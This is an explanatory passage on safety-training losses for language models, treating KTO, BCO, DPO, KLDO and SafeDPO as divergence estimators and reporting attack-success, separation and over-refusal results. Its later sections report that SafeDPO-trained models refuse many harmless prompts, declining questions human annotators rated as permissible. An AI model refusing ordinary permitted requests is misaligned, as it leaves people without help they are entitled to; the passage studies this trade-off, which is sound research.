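In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, a later paper from the same group, the open model Qwen2.5-7B had a distance of 2.48 before safety training. If the clusters were bell curves, their centres would be about 4.5 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them would sort about 99% of prompts correctly. Real clusters are less regular, and Haldar and colleagues show a base model whose clusters overlap. But the calculation shows that the distance can keep growing long after a model has the information it needs to sort the prompts.

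Also, this measurement concerns prompts, whereas the other three depend on replies. A model could recognise every harmful request and still answer it.

### Losses as distances between good and bad data

Haldar and colleagues also offer a theory of why training on good and bad replies should produce separation. They show that several common losses estimate a divergence between the good and bad replies in the training set. A divergence is a number that measures the difference between two distributions, like the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

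Let P(y) be the share of the good data that consists of reply y, and Q(y) the share of the bad data. Let s(y) be the score that goes into the logistic function σ. With equal weights and a fixed reference point, KTO's average loss on one good and one bad reply is

loss = Σ P(y) × [1 − σ(s(y))] + Σ Q(y) × σ(s(y)) = 1 − Σ [P(y) − Q(y)] × σ(s(y))

Training lowers the loss by moving σ towards 1 for replies that are more common in the good data and towards 0 for those more common in the bad data. In the limit, the last sum adds up P(y) − Q(y) over the replies where this difference is positive, which gives the total variation distance between the two datasets. KTO's lowest possible loss is therefore 1 minus that distance.

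BCO's cross-entropy loss gives a different distance. For each reply, the loss is lowest when σ(s) equals P/(P + Q), the chance that a randomly chosen copy of this reply has a good label if the two classes are equally large. The best score is therefore log(P/Q). Putting this back into the loss gives

lowest loss = log 4 − 2 × Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from P and from Q to their equal mixture. It is 0 for identical datasets and log 2, or about 0.69, for datasets with nothing in common.

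### A worked example

Suppose every labelled reply is either concise or rambling, and the model can't distinguish between replies of the same kind. Concise replies make up 80% of the good replies and 30% of the bad ones.

The total variation distance is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so KTO's loss can't fall below 0.5. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.13, so the cross-entropy loss can't fall below 1.39 − 0.27 = 1.12. The table shows the scores that minimize each loss if training can set them freely.

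| Loss | Concise | Rambling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (BCO without the shift) | 0.98 | −1.25 | 2.23 |
| Pairwise (DPO) | Not fixed | Not fixed | 2.23 |
| KTO | Rises without limit | Falls without limit | No limit |

The cross-entropy scores are log(0.8/0.3) for a concise reply and log(0.2/0.7) for a rambling one. They reflect how mixed the evidence is, since a concise reply has a 73% chance of being good and a rambling one has a 22% chance.

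For the pairwise loss, suppose each pair consists of a random good reply and a random bad one. The good reply is concise and the bad one rambling in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The other pairs contain two replies of the same kind and don't affect the gap between the concise and rambling scores. The gap that minimizes the loss is log(0.56/0.06), which is again 2.23, but adding the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged.

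KTO pushes scores to the extremes because it follows the majority label, as it does when judges disagree. The model learns to treat every rambling reply as bad, even though a fifth of the good replies ramble. In practice, KTO's gradient shrinks during training, so the scores stop changing well before they reach this limit.

The lowest possible loss depends only on the data. If a KTO run on this dataset reaches a loss of 0.5, no model can get a lower loss with the same labels. On another dataset, a loss of 0.5 might still be far above the minimum. A low final loss can therefore mean that the good and bad replies were easy to tell apart, not that the model has become more useful.

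### What a policy can reach

A policy's scores are limited because its probabilities have to add up to 1. If the reference model writes concise and rambling replies equally often and β is 0.1, the implied reward of concise replies can't exceed 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. The lowest loss plain cross-entropy can reach is then 1.22, with scores of about 0.07 for concise replies and −1.25 for rambling ones. Without the limit, it could reach 1.12.

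BCO's reward shift removes most of this obstacle. If the policy's implied rewards are 0.07 and −2.16, the average is −0.38 for the good data and −1.49 for the bad data. The shift δ is halfway between these averages, at −0.94. Subtracting it from the rewards gives scores of about 1.0 and −1.2, almost exactly those of the free classifier. This is another reason the shift might have improved BCO's results so much.

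In this example, an implied reward of −2.16 at β = 0.1 means a rambling reply is billions of times less likely than before, so the policy hardly ever rambles. Scores that reflect mixed evidence can therefore still produce one-sided behaviour.

### KLDO and the choice of divergence

If each loss corresponds to a divergence, a developer can choose a divergence and derive a loss from it. Haldar and colleagues did this with the KL divergence and called the result the KL-Divergence Optimizer (KLDO). According to a summary of *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, the loss is

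loss = −(average implied reward of good replies) + log(average of e^(implied reward) over bad replies)

In the example about concise and rambling replies, the lowest value of this loss is −0.53, where 0.53 is the KL divergence from the bad data to the good data. The best gap is again 2.23. Adding a constant to every implied reward raises the second term by as much as it lowers the first, so KLDO doesn't fix the level of the implied rewards either, even though it takes unpaired labels. The constant has to be the same for all prompts, whereas DPO allows a different one for each prompt.

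The argument for the KL divergence is that it stays sensitive when the good and bad data are already very different, such as when refusals make up 99% of the good data and 1% of the bad data.

| Refusals in good and bad data | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.98 | 0.64 | 4.5 |
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.69 | 6.9 |

Between the last two rows, total variation and Jensen–Shannon barely change because they are close to their upper limits, while KL grows by half. Later experiments by the same group cast doubt on whether KL's greater sensitivity makes a trained model safer.

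### Safety results by method

*f-GRPO & Beyond* trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same safety data with each loss and measured the distance between safe and harmful prompts. It also measured how often attacks succeeded on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and SALAD. The last column gives the score on IFEval, which tests how well the model follows instructions. The lower five rows use losses derived from a divergence.

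| Training | Internal distance | AdvBench attacks | SALAD attacks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.8 | 37.2% | 78.9% | 54.8% |
| KTO | 6.0 | 21.3% | 68.4% | 56.6% |
| BCO | 8.5 | 14.3% | 45.0% | 55.5% |
| KL | 8.3 | 22.1% | 56.5% | 56.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 9.1 | 16.7% | 54.0% | 54.7% |
| Total variation | 13.5 | 11.6% | 39.0% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 14.3 | 1.2% | 8.8% | 51.9% |
| Pearson χ² | 17.3 | 0.0% | 16.2% | 55.3% |

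BCO was clearly more robust than KTO, and KTO was more robust than DPO, but the three differed little in following instructions. The order was the same for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with average robustness scores of 55.9 for BCO, 37.3 for KTO and 27.6 for DPO. This average includes the internal distance, so it isn't independent evidence that distance and robustness are related. For the 7B model, though, the order is the same without the distance.

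These results favour the two single-label losses more strongly than most comparisons in the previous section did. One reason may be that the data contrasts refusing with complying, which judges can label clearly. The paper gives one figure per method, with no measure of variation between runs. It also took most of its training settings from earlier work, so some of the differences could come from tuning.

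The choice of divergence explains less of the results than the theory suggests. The KL loss, a close relative of KLDO, had the lowest average robustness of the six divergence-based losses at both model sizes. The total variation loss uses KTO's curve with the reference point fixed at zero, yet its internal distance was more than twice KTO's, and far fewer attacks succeeded against it than against KTO. The Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL losses have the same best scores, log(P/Q), but SALAD attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time with one and 8.8% with the other.

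These pairs of losses differ in how they push the scores during training. With reverse KL, the downward push on a bad reply never fades, and the upward push on a good reply grows exponentially if its implied reward falls. Real training stops long before the theoretical optimum, so these differences can matter more than the optimum itself.

### Does a larger distance make a model safer?

In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, models with a larger internal distance tend to resist SALAD attacks better, but there are clear exceptions. Across all 22 trained versions of the 7B model, including those trained on new replies, the correlation between internal distance and attack success is about −0.75. Haldar and colleagues found a relationship in the same direction in their earlier experiments.

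| Training | Internal distance | SALAD attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BCO | 8.5 | 45.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon, stored and new replies | 12.1 | 48.8% |
| DPO | 5.8 | 78.9% |
| Pearson χ², new replies only | 6.3 | 17.0% |

The Jensen–Shannon hybrid had a much larger distance than BCO but was no safer on this test. The Pearson version trained on new replies had almost the same distance as DPO, but far fewer attacks succeeded against it. Its IFEval score was only 43.5%, so some of its safety may have come from being worse at following requests in general.

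This correlation could arise even if the distance has no effect, because a loss that changes the model more may both move the clusters further apart and produce firmer refusals. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to change the distance without retraining the model's refusals, then see whether attacks became less successful. The experiments also covered only models with up to 7 billion parameters, and larger models may organise prompts differently.

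Greater separation also didn't make the models good at recognising toxic text. On ToxiGen, where the model classifies statements as hateful or not, the best of the 22 versions was right 60.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Compliance–refusal data

Haldar and colleagues built the compliance–refusal dataset used in these experiments. The good reply complies with a safe request or refuses a harmful one, and the bad reply does the opposite. In ordinary preference data, the two replies often both comply or both refuse.

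| Request | Ordinary preference pair | Compliance–refusal pair |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a frozen program | Clear instructions over vague ones | Clear instructions over a refusal |
| Help make a weapon | Polite refusal over a curt one | Polite refusal over instructions |

A model can get both ordinary pairs right by preferring the better-written reply, without distinguishing the harmful request from the safe one. This doesn't work for the compliance–refusal pairs, because complying is right for one request and wrong for the other. To fit both, the model has to distinguish safe requests from harmful ones, and so in effect classify the prompts. This is how Haldar and colleagues link training on replies to separation among prompts.

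In the reported experiments, compliance–refusal data produced both a larger internal distance and safer models than standard preference data. The larger distance is partly a result of the design, since it is measured between safe and harmful prompts and the data trains models to make that distinction, so the improvement in safety is more informative.

To build this data, someone has to write or generate a refusal for every safe request and a harmful reply for every harmful one. The good and bad replies also differ so much that the model can't learn from them which of two helpful answers is better. A developer who wants the model to learn that too needs comparisons between helpful answers as well as safety labels.

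### SafeDPO

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of label in one pairwise loss. Judges record which reply is more helpful and label each reply safe or unsafe. SafeDPO then edits the pairs before training. The table shows how these editing rules apply to the question about mixing bleach and ammonia when the judge prefers the more detailed reply.

| Preferred | Rejected | Safe replies | Treatment |
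|---|---|---|---|
| No, it makes toxic gas. | No. | Both | Keep |
| No, it makes toxic gas. | Yes. | Preferred only | Keep and add a margin |
| Yes, if you open a window. | No. | Rejected only | Swap and add a margin |
| Yes, if you open a window. | Yes. | Neither | Drop |

The rules follow from a strict version of the RLHF objective, in which the policy must never produce an unsafe reply. This is the same as giving unsafe replies a reward of minus infinity. The best policy divides all the probability among the safe replies, in proportion to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). The next table compares this policy with the ordinary solution, using invented rewards and β = 1.

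| Reply | Reference probability | Helpfulness reward | Best policy, ordinary | Best policy, safe replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, it makes toxic gas. | 0.2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| No. | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Yes, if you open a window. | 0.4 | 2 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Yes. | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The odds between the two safe replies are the same in both solutions, so the constraint removes the dangerous advice without changing which safe reply is more likely. The constraint requires the reference model to give a safe reply nonzero probability for every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a refusal is always possible.

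Under this objective, a safe reply always ranks above an unsafe one, even if the judge found the unsafe one more helpful, so SafeDPO swaps the third pair in the table of rules. Kim and colleagues prove that DPO on the edited pairs has the same solution as the strict objective, but the proof assumes exact optimisation. The loss still depends only on the gap between two replies, so with limited data and training, the model may still produce unsafe replies, and the safe reply may lose probability too.

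### The safety margin

For a pair with one safe and one unsafe reply, SafeDPO subtracts a constant Δ from the usual margin:

loss = −log σ(margin − Δ)

With the margin, training has to widen the gap between safe and unsafe replies further to reach the same loss. Kim and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the best policy, because the best gap is already infinite and remains infinite after subtracting a constant. *BSO* (2026), another study of safety training, calls the margin a heuristic that doesn't come from the objective. Both descriptions are correct, since the margin changes how training proceeds but not which policy is best in theory.

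At the start of training, a pair's weight in the gradient is 0.5 if Δ = 0 and almost 1 if Δ = 10. With Δ = 10 and β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.5 only after the gap between the two log-probabilities has grown by 100. A very large Δ therefore keeps the weight near 1 throughout training, and unweighted losses are unstable for the same reason. Kim and colleagues found that safety was high for every value of Δ from 0 to 20, but helpfulness got worse at 50.

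### Safety and helpfulness after SafeDPO

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset with about 27,000 training pairs. They compared SafeDPO with ordinary DPO trained on helpfulness preferences, DPO trained on judgements of which reply was safer, and DPO trained after removing every pair whose preferred reply was unsafe. They also tested SafeRLHF, which uses reinforcement learning with separate models for reward and harm, and SACPO, which trains for helpfulness first and safety afterwards.

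About 97% of SafeDPO's replies were safe according to a scoring model, and 100% according to GPT-4. Filtering out the pairs with an unsafe winner produced far fewer safe replies. In the filtered data, whenever a safe reply beats an unsafe one, it is also the more helpful reply, so the model can fit these pairs by learning to be helpful. Only the swapped pairs teach it to choose safety when the two conflict, which probably explains the difference. SafeDPO was also very safe with Δ = 0, and adding the safety margin to ordinary DPO didn't produce similar results, so editing the pairs matters more than the margin.

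SafeDPO's measured effect on helpfulness differed between an automatic scorer and human annotators. The scorer was a reward model trained on pairs, so its zero point was arbitrary. Kim and colleagues therefore rescaled its scores so that the fine-tuned starting model got 0 and DPO on helpfulness preferences got 10. SafeDPO scored 4.86 on this scale, which suggests that it was more helpful than the starting model. Five human annotators disagreed after judging two replies from each model to 100 test questions.

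| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0.43 | 0.868 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

The annotators found the starting model by far the most helpful, because it answered questions that the safer models declined. Kim and colleagues attribute the conflict to different definitions of helpfulness, and they suspect that GPT-4 also rates safe replies as more helpful. A developer who relied on the automatic scores would conclude that the extra safety did not make the model less helpful. SafeDPO and SafeRLHF were practically equal on both measures, but SafeDPO is much simpler to train.

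### Over-refusal after SafeDPO

On XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, SafeDPO gave no unsafe replies to the 200 harmful prompts. It also fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 harmless ones.

| Training | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness preferences | 14.5% | 0% | 14.5 |
| DPO, unsafe winners removed | 26.5% | 0.4% | 26.1 |
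| DPO, safety preferences | 81.5% | 4.0% | 77.5 |
| SafeRLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% | 81.3 |
| SACPO | 86.0% | 2.4% | 83.6 |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% | 87.6 |

Comparing replies by safety accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary DPO, even without good-or-bad labels. SafeDPO adds another 18.5 points on harmful prompts but refuses three times as many harmless ones. It separates harmful from harmless prompts best by the simple difference, but leads SACPO by only 4 points. Kim and colleagues used SACPO's published model instead of retraining it, so that comparison is less controlled than the ones between versions of DPO.

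Over-refusal matters more than the difference in rates suggests, because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones in normal use. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful. At the rates in the table, SACPO would give 14 unsafe replies and refuse about 240 harmless requests, while SafeDPO would give no unsafe replies and refuse about 1,230 harmless requests. Both refusal counts would be lower in practice because XSTest's harmless prompts are harder than everyday ones. But a developer still has to decide whether avoiding 14 unsafe replies is worth hundreds of unnecessary refusals. It may well be if those replies contain instructions that could kill someone, but probably not if they are mildly rude jokes.

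### Pairs with two unsafe replies

When both replies in a pair are unsafe, dropping the pair avoids training the model to prefer one of them, such as "Yes, if you open a window" in answer to a question about bleach. But it also discards two labelled examples of what not to write.

The lost pairs are concentrated on the prompts where the model most needs training. If a fraction u of the model's replies to a prompt are unsafe, and the two replies in a pair are independent, both are unsafe with probability u².

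| Unsafe replies to the prompt | Pairs dropped |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% |

A likelihood-based loss can use these replies by making both less likely, and the CRINGE loss reduced unsafe replies by penalising bad examples in this way. The removed probability may still go to another unsafe reply, particularly if the model has few safe replies it might give instead. A developer can avoid this by writing one safe answer to the prompt and pairing it with each unsafe reply. The dropped pair about bleach then becomes two useful pairs, with "No, it makes toxic gas" preferred in both.
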